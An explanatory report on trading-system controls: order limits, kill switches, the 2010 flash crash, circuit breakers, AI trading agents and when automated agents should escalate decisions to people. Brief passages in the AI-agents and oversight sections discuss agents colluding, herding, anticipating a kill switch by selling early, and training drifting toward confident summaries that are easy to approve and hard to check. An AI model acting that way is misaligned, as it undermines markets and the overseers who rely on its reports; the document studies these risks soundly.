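Limits on outgoing orders apply to both kinds of failure because they don't depend on the cause. A cap on the desk's losses would have worked the same way whether the quotes came from test data or a programming error.

These limits are much weaker against a slow decline. A program with a degraded forecast may buy ordinary quantities at ordinary prices but choose the wrong shares. If it makes 1,000 trades a day and loses $20 on each, it loses $20,000 a day, and a daily loss limit of $100,000 will never stop it. Order limits cap how fast a program can lose money, but the firm needs a test such as CUSUM to detect when the forecast has got worse.

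### Limits before an order leaves

The American duties are in Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The European Union duties are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017). Both let firms choose the size of their limits.

| Control | US rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
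| Price and size | Reject orders outside price or size limits, and apparent duplicates | Price collars, and maximum order value, volume and number of messages |
| Total exposure | Reject orders that would exceed capital or credit thresholds | Block or cancel orders that endanger the firm's risk thresholds |
| Repeated execution | No specific duty | Disable the system after a set number, until a designated person re-enables it |
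| Monitoring | Immediate reports of executed trades to surveillance staff | Alerts within five seconds |
| Kill switch | No specific duty | Ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Review | Yearly, with certification by the chief executive | Yearly self-assessment, and yearly test of shutdown arrangements |

A price collar blocks an order whose price is too far from a reference price. With a reference of $100 and a collar of 5%, the firm cannot send an order to buy at $106. But the reference is also an upstream signal. If the feed freezes at $100 while the market falls to $80, the collar blocks a sensible sale at $80 and allows a purchase at $100. A trading strategy that reads the same frozen feed will try to make that purchase, so the collar is more useful if its reference comes from a different source. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, recommends in *Market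 Access Rule* that firms be able to substitute another reference, such as the last sale or the previous close, when the usual one is unavailable. This helps when a price is missing, but not when the feed delivers a wrong price on time.

Size limits on single orders would not have caught Knight's fault, because its executions averaged only about 100 shares. The US rule also covers orders that add up to too much over a short period. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to catch a program stuck in a loop.

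A limit on total exposure has to include orders that have not yet been filled. Suppose a desk holds $900,000 of shares under a $1 million limit, and its program sends ten orders to buy another $100,000 each. If the check counts only completed trades, it may pass all ten, taking the desk to $1.9 million. Knight's position limits for its trading groups left out unfilled orders in this way. The EU regulation requires firms to count every order towards the limits as soon as they send it.

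The limit on repeated execution works even when nobody knows what a reasonable price or position would be. The firm sets how many times a strategy may run, and the system switches itself off when it reaches that number. Knight's router averaged 19,000 executions per customer order, so even a limit of a few hundred would have stopped it early. A designated person must turn the system back on, so the program cannot resume the same loop on its own.

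#### Overrides

A limit protects a firm only if the people under pressure to trade can't remove it. ESMA distinguishes a hard block, which the trading desk can't override on its own, from a soft block, which warns the trader at a lower threshold and allows the order if the trader deliberately confirms it. Traders must not get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. The EU regulation lets a firm send a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated individual must authorize it.

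Regulators still find gaps in these controls. The exchange Nasdaq Texas fined the broker TD Securities (USA) $85,000, partly because the firm had no adequate system until July 2025 for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, on what appears to be the same case, adds that one price limit was 5%, while the exchange's guideline for clear errors was 3%. The firm's predecessor also had not applied that limit to orders that clients had amended electronically. FINRA reports that some other firms exempted whole types of order from their price controls, much as Knight exempted auction orders. It also found firms that raised a limit for the day without making sure it returned to its old value.

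### Alerts and the kill switch

Under the EU regulation, the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk control function must both monitor it in real time, with systems that raise an alert within five seconds of the event. At its average pace, Knight's system made about 7,400 executions and built up about $12 million of unwanted positions in five seconds, before anyone could have read such an alert. Alerts are therefore a poor substitute for automatic blocks when a faulty program trades this quickly. They are more useful for catching odd behaviour that stays within every limit.

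The monitoring also has to keep working when trading is heaviest. The regulation requires firms to reconcile their records with those of exchanges and brokers, and to do so in real time when the exchanges and brokers supply real-time data. Once a year, firms must test their systems and controls at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A monitor like PMON, which fell behind in heavy trading, might have failed such a test. A runaway program could still exceed the tested volumes, so a firm should also decide what happens when the monitor lags. The safest default is probably to block new orders until it catches up.

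The regulation's kill switch cancels orders that are still waiting at an exchange. That alone would not have been enough at Knight, because Power Peg would have kept sending new ones. The regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut down the algorithm or the whole trading system. Firms must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind it, so they can stop one strategy without stopping the others. ESMA describes a range of responses to an alert, from halting one algorithm in one security to withdrawing from the market.

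Many delegated agents run on another company's software. ESMA expects a firm that outsources its algorithms to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent or help. A shop with a hosted purchasing agent could apply the same principle by keeping control of the agent's payment account.

### Supervisory findings since 2025

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate limits at all ten. Many applied the limits on an internal server, which stopped any order that breached them from leaving the firm. Most of the weaknesses were in how firms managed their controls. Some had not clearly recorded who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions.

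ESMA's non-binding briefing followed an EU-wide supervisory exercise in 2024, prompted by a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA found that most firms had limits, but that practices varied and were not always robust. The briefing also covers upstream signals. Some firms use neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional programs then turn into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA expects firms to set their limits to account for the full range of possible signals. A limit based only on a model's past signals could be too loose for an extreme one. ESMA also suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after replacing a data feed, retraining a model or changing the logic of the kill switch.

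The American market access rule may change slightly. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611, which restricts trading at prices worse than those quoted elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the market access rule among those that would need conforming amendments. That rule refers to Rule 611 in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so the amendment should not affect the duties in the table.

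### The cost of a halt

A halt stops new trades but leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought or sold. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales were similar in size, so a 1% fall across the market would have cost it only about $3.5 million. Its actual loss was about 7% of the combined positions. Much of that loss probably came from Knight's own effect on prices, both while the router was running and when the firm closed the positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%. An earlier halt would have left Knight with smaller positions, which usually cost less per share to close.

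A kill switch that cancels all waiting orders can increase a firm's risk. Suppose a program has bought $10 million of shares and has an order waiting to sell the same value of index futures, to offset losses if the market falls. Cancelling that order leaves the shares unprotected. If the market then falls by 2%, the firm loses about $200,000 that the order might have saved. Other traders can suffer too, for example if the firm supplies many of the quotes in a thinly traded share and withdraws them all at once.

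The EU regulation therefore requires firms to set a policy in advance on when to use the kill switch, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions that remain. They must also be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. A useful intermediate step is to block orders that would enlarge a position while allowing those that reduce it. If the price feed is in doubt, the halted program shouldn't choose the reducing orders, because it would price them from the same feed. A trader or a simpler program with a different source of prices can choose them.

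The shop's agent should also distinguish between new and existing commitments. If its milk forecast becomes doubtful, the agent can stop ordering more milk without cancelling tomorrow's bread order. Milk already on the lorry will still arrive, so any limit on the shop's stock should count deliveries on the way as well as cartons on the shelf.

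## What happens when many traders stop at once

When a trading firm halts a faulty program, as Knight Capital should have done sooner, it also withdraws the prices the program was offering to other traders. One firm's withdrawal seldom matters, but if many firms withdraw together, the price can move so far that it is no longer a useful signal for anyone still trading.

Suppose ten firms each buy 1,000 shares for every 1% that the price falls, so a sale of 25,000 shares lowers the price by 2.5%. If one firm has a rule to stop buying after a 2% fall, the price falls by 2.56%. But if five firms stop at 2% and four more at 2.5%, the last firm must buy the remaining 2,500 shares alone, and the price falls by 5%. Although each rule is sensible for the firm that uses it, together the rules double the fall and give a worse signal to every other program that follows the price.

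### The crash of May 6, 2010

Something similar happened in US markets one afternoon in 2010. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the events in a joint report that September, published as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. Buyers' standing orders for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk from $6.0 billion to $2.7 billion, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a timeline by the securities industry body SIFMA. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

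The fund's program in effect used trading volume as a signal of how much selling the market could absorb, and that signal degraded. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and seldom hold what they buy for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Volume rose although few buyers had arrived who would keep the contracts, so the program sold faster. The E-mini fell 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, then another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

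At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and set off another. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the exchange stopped matching trades if such a cascade would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a percent. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had been before the drop.

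The pause applied only to futures. Some of the worst prices in individual shares and exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share) came after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those securities' 2:40 prices.

### Why the firms paused

Many trading firms had set their own systems to pause after large price moves, losses or inconsistent data, and people then had to decide whether to restart them. Traders told the regulators' staff that they had wondered whether the extreme prices were real or a data error. They also worried about their risk limits and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, others offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number left the market completely.

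Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40, changed hands for one cent. The trade was genuine, though it was reasonable to suspect a data error. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had to display a price at all times, so they posted "stub quotes", such as one cent or $100,000, that they never expected anyone to use. When the serious offers disappeared, orders to sell at any price were filled at the stub quotes. The feed reported the one-cent price accurately, but an agent would have been right to reject it as implausible because it had almost nothing to do with Accenture's value.

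Some of the data were late. For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, according to ForexLive (2010). At the E-mini's fastest rate of decline, a price 15 seconds old was 1.7% too high. Firms that traded on the exchange's faster private feeds often checked them against the public one, so the delay could make the two differ and trigger a pause. The joint report did not find that the delays caused the crash, but it accepted that they could have added to the withdrawals. Comparing two sources is good practice for one firm, as the Boeing case showed, but here one fault could set off the same check at many firms within a few minutes.

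Firms also worried that the exchanges would cancel trades afterwards, as they did for those at least 60% away from the earlier price. Suppose a firm bought a $40 share at $14, sold it at $28, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase. The firm would then have to buy a share at about $40 to cover the sale, and would lose $12 instead of making $14. So even a firm that was sure the low prices were wrong could have good reason not to buy.

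The joint report concluded that one participant's withdrawal may not affect the market much, but that a liquidity crisis can develop when many withdraw at once. (A market is liquid when people can trade quickly without moving the price much.) A firm that keeps quoting takes a risk that benefits everyone else, so each firm will tend to stop sooner than would be best for the market. This is an argument for a market-wide pause, so that nobody has to trade while others check their data.

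### Disputes about the cause

Pengelly reported at the time, in *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash*, that not everyone accepted the regulators' account. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected that the fund's order was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would trade immediately, and so could not have chased the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trading, found that half of its orders did have to trade immediately. They suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest fund tracking the same index broke down. Easley and colleagues point out that the pattern of orders was already unusually dangerous for market makers in the hours before the crash.

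In April 2015 the US Department of Justice pursued another explanation, charging Navinder Sarao, a trader working in Britain, with 22 criminal counts. He had placed E-mini sell orders worth about $200 million that he planned to cancel, and had changed or replaced them 19,000 times, according to doc.surf's *2010 flash crash*. This practice, known as spoofing, makes sellers look more numerous than they are. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but his plea does not establish how much he contributed to the crash. By the CFTC's own account, he had switched off his main program about five minutes before the low.

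The evidence on who stopped trading is also mixed. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade and found that the relation between holdings and prices did not change for high-frequency traders when prices fell, but did change for slower market makers. The two groups together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Liquidity in the futures market may therefore have run out mainly because these firms had reached the largest positions they were willing to hold, even without many of them stopping at once. The evidence that firms stopped together is stronger for individual shares, where firms told regulators that they had paused.

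### Price bands and market-wide halts

The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger during the flash crash of May 2010 because the Dow Jones index fell by at most 998.5 points, or about 9%, and the first threshold was 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have paused trading so late in the afternoon. Regulators later lowered the thresholds, switched the index to the S&P 500, and introduced pauses for single shares.

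The first version, in June 2010, paused trading in a share after a trade 10% away from its recent price, so one mistaken trade could stop the market in that share. Limit Up–Limit Down, a scheme regulators approved in 2012, uses price bands to block such trades. A data processor averages the prices of each share's trades over the last five minutes and publishes a band around that average. For a large company averaging $100, the band is usually $95 to $105, and exchanges may not execute trades outside it. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $95, buyers have 15 seconds to accept the offers at that price. If they don't, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

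| US mechanism | Trigger | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Single share, large company | 5% from the five-minute average, lasting 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Single share, most others above $3 | 10% from the average, lasting 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Whole stock market, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% from the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Whole stock market, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Rest of the day |

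The bands are wider for lower-priced shares and, for many shares, near the close. Because the average moves with the market, the bands slow a fall but don't limit its total size, as the market-wide levels do. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a guide from the law firm Sidley, explains that futures have their own limits, which differ by contract. The Chicago exchange also still uses very short pauses. They typically last 2 to 10 seconds and cancel the orders that triggered them, according to Topstep, a company that funds futures traders.

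Pauses in single shares can themselves damage a signal. On August 24, 2015, E-mini futures fell to their 5% limit and paused just before the stock market opened, according to the CFA Institute. Firms that trade an exchange-traded fund work out its value from futures and the shares it holds. Because the futures had paused that morning and many shares had also paused or not yet opened, many firms could not price the funds with confidence. They quoted cautiously or not at all, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities that day, mostly in such funds.

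### Do circuit breakers calm a market?

A pause gives buyers time to notice a low price and everyone time to check the data. The E-mini's recovery in 2010 is the standard example, though we can't tell from one recovery what would have happened without the pause. The fund's program kept selling after the pause while prices rose, so the recovery did not happen because the program stopped selling.

The market-wide breakers got their main test at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 fell 7% and trading halted for 15 minutes on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed volatility without causing harm, though its own members helped to run the system it was assessing. On three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, at losses of 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%. These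 losses don't show that the halts failed, because the news was very bad and the index never reached the 13% level.

Single-share pauses provide many more cases to study. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compares paused shares on the Nasdaq exchange with similar episodes without a pause. The pauses tended to break price trends and helped prices to settle on new information. However, volatility was higher afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. This suggests that a pause makes the price a better signal but more expensive to trade on, which is better for a pension fund that can wait than for a firm that must sell within the hour.

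The most serious objection to a halt is that expecting one can make it more likely. A trader who has to sell today, and sees the index down 6.5% with a halt at 7%, may sell at once for fear of being locked in. If many traders do this, they push the price toward the limit, which economists call the "magnet effect". *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect with investors who trade to share risk and know that a halt would stop them from doing so. In the model, the breaker lowers the share price and raises its volatility, so the market is more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without a breaker. The effect grows as the price approaches the limit.

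Evidence from real markets is less uniform. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where no share could move more than 7% in a day. Prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but only weakly towards the lower one, the limit that matters in a crash. A daily price limit also differs from a short halt, because it can trap a seller until the next morning.

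#### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016, and abandoned it after four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On the first day the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and its loss reached 7% a minute or two after the halt ended. Trading that day lasted about 14 minutes in total. That evening the securities regulator suspended the system, saying it had a magnet effect and had done more harm than good.

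The design made such an effect likely. After the first halt, traders knew that another fall of 2 percentage points would prevent them from trading until the next day. In the United States, the second threshold is 6 points below the first and triggers only another 15-minute halt. China's index had also often moved by 5% during the previous summer, so an ordinary bad day could trigger the first halt.

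But traders also had other reasons to sell. The currency was falling, economic data were weak, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index fell another 5% on January 11, two trading days after the breaker was removed. The speed of the falls after each halt is therefore better evidence of a magnet effect than their size. A stopping rule that many traders can anticipate needs a threshold well outside the normal range and a short first stop that does not lead traders to expect a much longer one.

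### The feed fault of June 3, 2024

A circuit breaker also relies on a signal that can fail. US exchanges all take their price bands from shared data processors. On the morning of June 3, 2024, the processor for shares listed in New York published incorrect bands. According to the Consolidated Tape Association, which oversees that processor, the fault lasted from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. and may have come from new software. Trading stopped in as many as 40 securities, although nothing unusual had happened to the companies.

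The bands also failed to block bad trades. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares had closed at about $627,400 but appeared at $185.10, a fall of 99.97%. A correct 5% band would have blocked a trade at that price. The processor's operators ended the fault by switching to a backup site that still ran the old software, and the exchange later cancelled the trades made at mistaken prices.

During the halt, some people mistook the last price for a real one. Customers of Interactive Brokers placed orders to buy Berkshire's shares at whatever price was available, presumably expecting to pay about $185. When trading resumed, those orders pushed the price as high as $741,971. The broker took over many of the positions and lost about $48 million. Orders with a maximum price would have avoided the loss, because a maximum limits the harm from a bad signal even when the buyer doesn't recognise it as bad.

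Every exchange used the same bands, so none could check its bands against another's. The processor could have compared each new band with the previous close or with the last valid band before publishing it. Exchanges could run the same comparison, but they would need to agree on how to respond. If some halted a share and others kept trading it, prices would come from only part of the market.

### AI trading agents

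The Bank of England has spent much of 2026 asking whether AI agents could make traders buy, sell or stop together more often. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April that it was testing for "herding", after the committee had accused it of waiting to see what happened. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, set out the concern at a central banking conference in June.

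Breeden (2026) argued in *Agents of change* that AI agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She thought this more likely if the agents' objectives had drifted from their original goals. Language models from different companies make correlated errors, which gives some support to her concern, although the tests that showed this used exam questions rather than trades. If ten firms' agents misread the same headline, the price may collapse even though each firm stays within its own limits.

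The Bank is running Project Logos with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The project puts language-model agents into a simulated market as portfolio managers to find out which features of their design lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further and called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

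In a speech on November 11 called *Principals and Agents*, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Hall had raised the first two dangers in 2024, when he also said that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

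#### Doubts about a switch

A switch that stops only AI agents could repeat the mass withdrawal of 2010. Suppose agents supply 60% of the standing orders to buy a share. Turning them off leaves 40%, so the same sale moves the price two and a half times as far. The potential harm grows with the market's reliance on agents for liquidity. A short pause for all traders avoids this imbalance, and five seconds gives a program plenty of time to recheck its data.

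Whoever operates the switch also has to know which orders come from agents. The Financial Policy Committee said in November that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If an agent chooses a firm's trades but a person submits them, the orders could be counted as either the agent's or the person's.

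Agents might also anticipate the switch. If an agent has learned that a certain fall will lock it out of the market, it may do best to sell early, and identical agents would sell at the same moment. Project Logos could test for this by running the same simulated crash with and without a switch, and by varying whether the agents know the threshold.

The danger may not be close. Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and the Financial Policy Committee still considers its use in the most important financial functions limited. An October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 46% of responding financial firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of work, so they don't show how many agents trade. In St. Clair's (2026) *Agentic traders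 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, human traders said the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in saying so, and Breeden warned that the position could change quickly. Herding could also begin before agents place any orders, if people at different firms trade on research from the same few models.

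## Escalating to a person

Halts and circuit breakers take effect before anyone knows what is wrong. An agent with more time can escalate the decision to a person, who may know something the agent can't observe, for example that a new bakery has opened across the street. But people are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask.

### When asking pays

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the basic rule for machines that classify items and may decline the doubtful ones. The machine should decline when its chance of being wrong is greater than the harm of declining divided by the harm of an error. If declining does a fifth as much harm as an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

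Chow assigned a fixed penalty to declining, as if whoever took over would handle every item equally well. Later research on "learning to defer", a problem that *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues, also accounts for the person's errors. The agent should hand over a decision when its expected loss from acting exceeds the person's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. An agent that instead escalates whatever it finds hardest may ask about cases the person finds just as hard, which adds the penalty without improving the decision.

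In the shop's case with c = 3, buying a batch that doesn't sell loses 3, and skipping one that would have sold forgoes 1. Suppose the manager judges 90% of batches correctly and asking costs 0.3. For a batch with a 60% chance of selling, the agent's best choice without asking is to skip it, for an expected loss of 0.6. If the agent asks, the expected loss from the manager's mistakes is 0.18. Adding the cost of asking brings the total to 0.48, so the agent should ask. By the same calculation, it should ask whenever the chance of a sale is between 50% and 86%, buy without asking above that range, and skip the batch below it. If the manager is right only 70% of the time, the agent should never ask.

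An agent can learn such a rule from examples. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that a trained score comparing the model with the expert reproduces Chow's rule when the designer bases the cut-off on the cost of deferring. It is harder to find out how good the expert is. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* points out that most methods assume this information is already available, although somebody has to pay to collect it. If the shop's manager judges 50 test batches and gets 40 right, the manager's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. Across that range, the agent's best policy goes from never asking the manager to asking often.

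### Rare faults and frequent alerts

Agents often escalate because a detector has raised an alert. If faults are rare, most alerts are false even when the detector is good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 signals have degraded, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the healthy ones. On average, it raises 59 alerts, of which 9.5 are real.

| Detector | Alerts per 1,000 signals | Real faults among them | Share of alerts that are real |
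|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, flags 5% of healthy signals | 59 | 9.5 | 16% |
| Catches 100%, flags 5% | 59.5 | 10 | 17% |
| Catches 95%, flags 1% | 19.4 | 9.5 | 49% |
| Two independent 95%/5% tests, both must fire | 11.5 | 9.0 | 78% |

At ten minutes per alert, the reviewer spends about an hour on the first detector's alerts for each real fault found. Reducing false alarms would shorten that time a lot, but catching every fault would barely change it. The last row assumes that the two tests err independently, so the second should use different evidence, such as the shop's sales records.

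An alert that is 16% likely to be real may not justify a review. When a review cost the shop 1.5 and stayed valid for ten decisions, the agent did best by following the forecast until the probability of degradation reached 25%. After a single alert, it can update that probability and wait for more evidence.

False alerts also affect how people respond to true ones. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled earlier experiments and estimated that people do worse with a diagnostic aid than without one if it is right less than about 70% of the time. The first detector in the table is right 95% of the time because it stays silent about most healthy signals. But the reviewer sees only the alerts, and five out of six are false. In a study of a clinical reminder system, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became less likely to accept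 reminders as they received more of them, particularly repeated ones. If the shop's reviewer starts dismissing half of all alerts unread, the detector and reviewer together will catch fewer than five of the ten faults, even though the detector still flags 95% of them.

### 711 warnings at Citigroup

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary overrode hundreds of warnings with one click. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), this created a set of orders worth $444 billion.

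The trader did check the total, but the field that displayed it had failed without warning. The field multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 instead of the true price of $7,684.40. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

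A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which the trader could override all at once without reading them. The warning about the total size was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, because calculating it depended on the missing market data. After the trader clicked through, a second pop-up showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

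Hard blocks removed $248 billion of the orders, and other automatic controls later suspended most of the rest. The system still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes before the trader noticed a strange position on another screen and cancelled the orders, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The people monitoring the orders did not stop them either. The responsible team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market had fallen. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK banks and investment firms, reports that another team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later. As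 with Knight's unread emails, the firm had the information but nobody acted on it in time.

Habit may have contributed to the trader's click. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year found that managers did not monitor whether traders' overrides were appropriate. The regulators did not measure the effect of habit. The pop-up's design also made careless approval easy, because a trader could override every warning with one click but had to scroll through about 40 screens to read them all.

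A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped it without asking the trader anything. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk added one at $4 billion eleven days after the error. A block is safer than asking a person when no plausible exception could justify the action.

### One fault, many questions

A firm usually plans its reviewers' workload around the number of questions they get on an average day. A fault that many agents share can produce far more than that within an hour.

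On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the requests for confirmation came in a spike, and the backlog delayed some replies.

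Waymo's (2026) filing with California's transport regulator gives more detail. At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, adding to the congestion, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, some of them due to ordinary traffic or other drivers. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

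The backlog also affected city dispatchers. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. So a firm's escalation channel can fail for outsiders when they need it to move a stopped vehicle.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 300 shops each have a purchasing agent that normally asks one question in a ten-hour day, or 30 questions an hour in total. Three reviewers who each answer 15 an hour can keep up. If a fault at the forecaster makes every agent ask once an hour, 300 questions arrive each hour and the reviewers answer only 45. After one hour, 255 questions are waiting, which is nearly six hours of work for the three reviewers. Keeping up would take 20 reviewers, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

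Grouping the questions saves staff time, because all 300 agents need to know whether the forecaster has a fault, and one person can answer for all of them. Waymo's changes after the power cut work this way. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars context and reduces the number of requests. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond before the queue builds up. A mistake in a shared answer reaches every agent, so the answer deserves a more careful check than one for a single shop would.

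Stopped agents can also obstruct each other. In an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent.

When grouping isn't possible, the agents should ask less as the queue grows, because each question delays the others. In the deferral example, raising the penalty for asking from 0.3 to 0.45 narrows the range in which the agent should ask from 50–86% to about 63–80%. At 0.6 the range disappears, and the agent does better deciding alone.

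### Whether oversight wears people out

Supervising AI agents may also erode the abilities that supervision requires, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues. Users face repeated requests for approval, along with more plans, tool calls and reasoning than they can read, and they stop paying close attention. The paper calls this "approval fatigue". Over a longer period, people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because it leaves operators least prepared for the rare failures in which they are most needed.

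Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve and harder to check.

This position paper draws on other people's studies, and some of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts and from research on chatbots. It doesn't measure how quickly people get worse at reviewing agents' escalations. It does consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while the work is under way. This difference is a reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they can't adapt.

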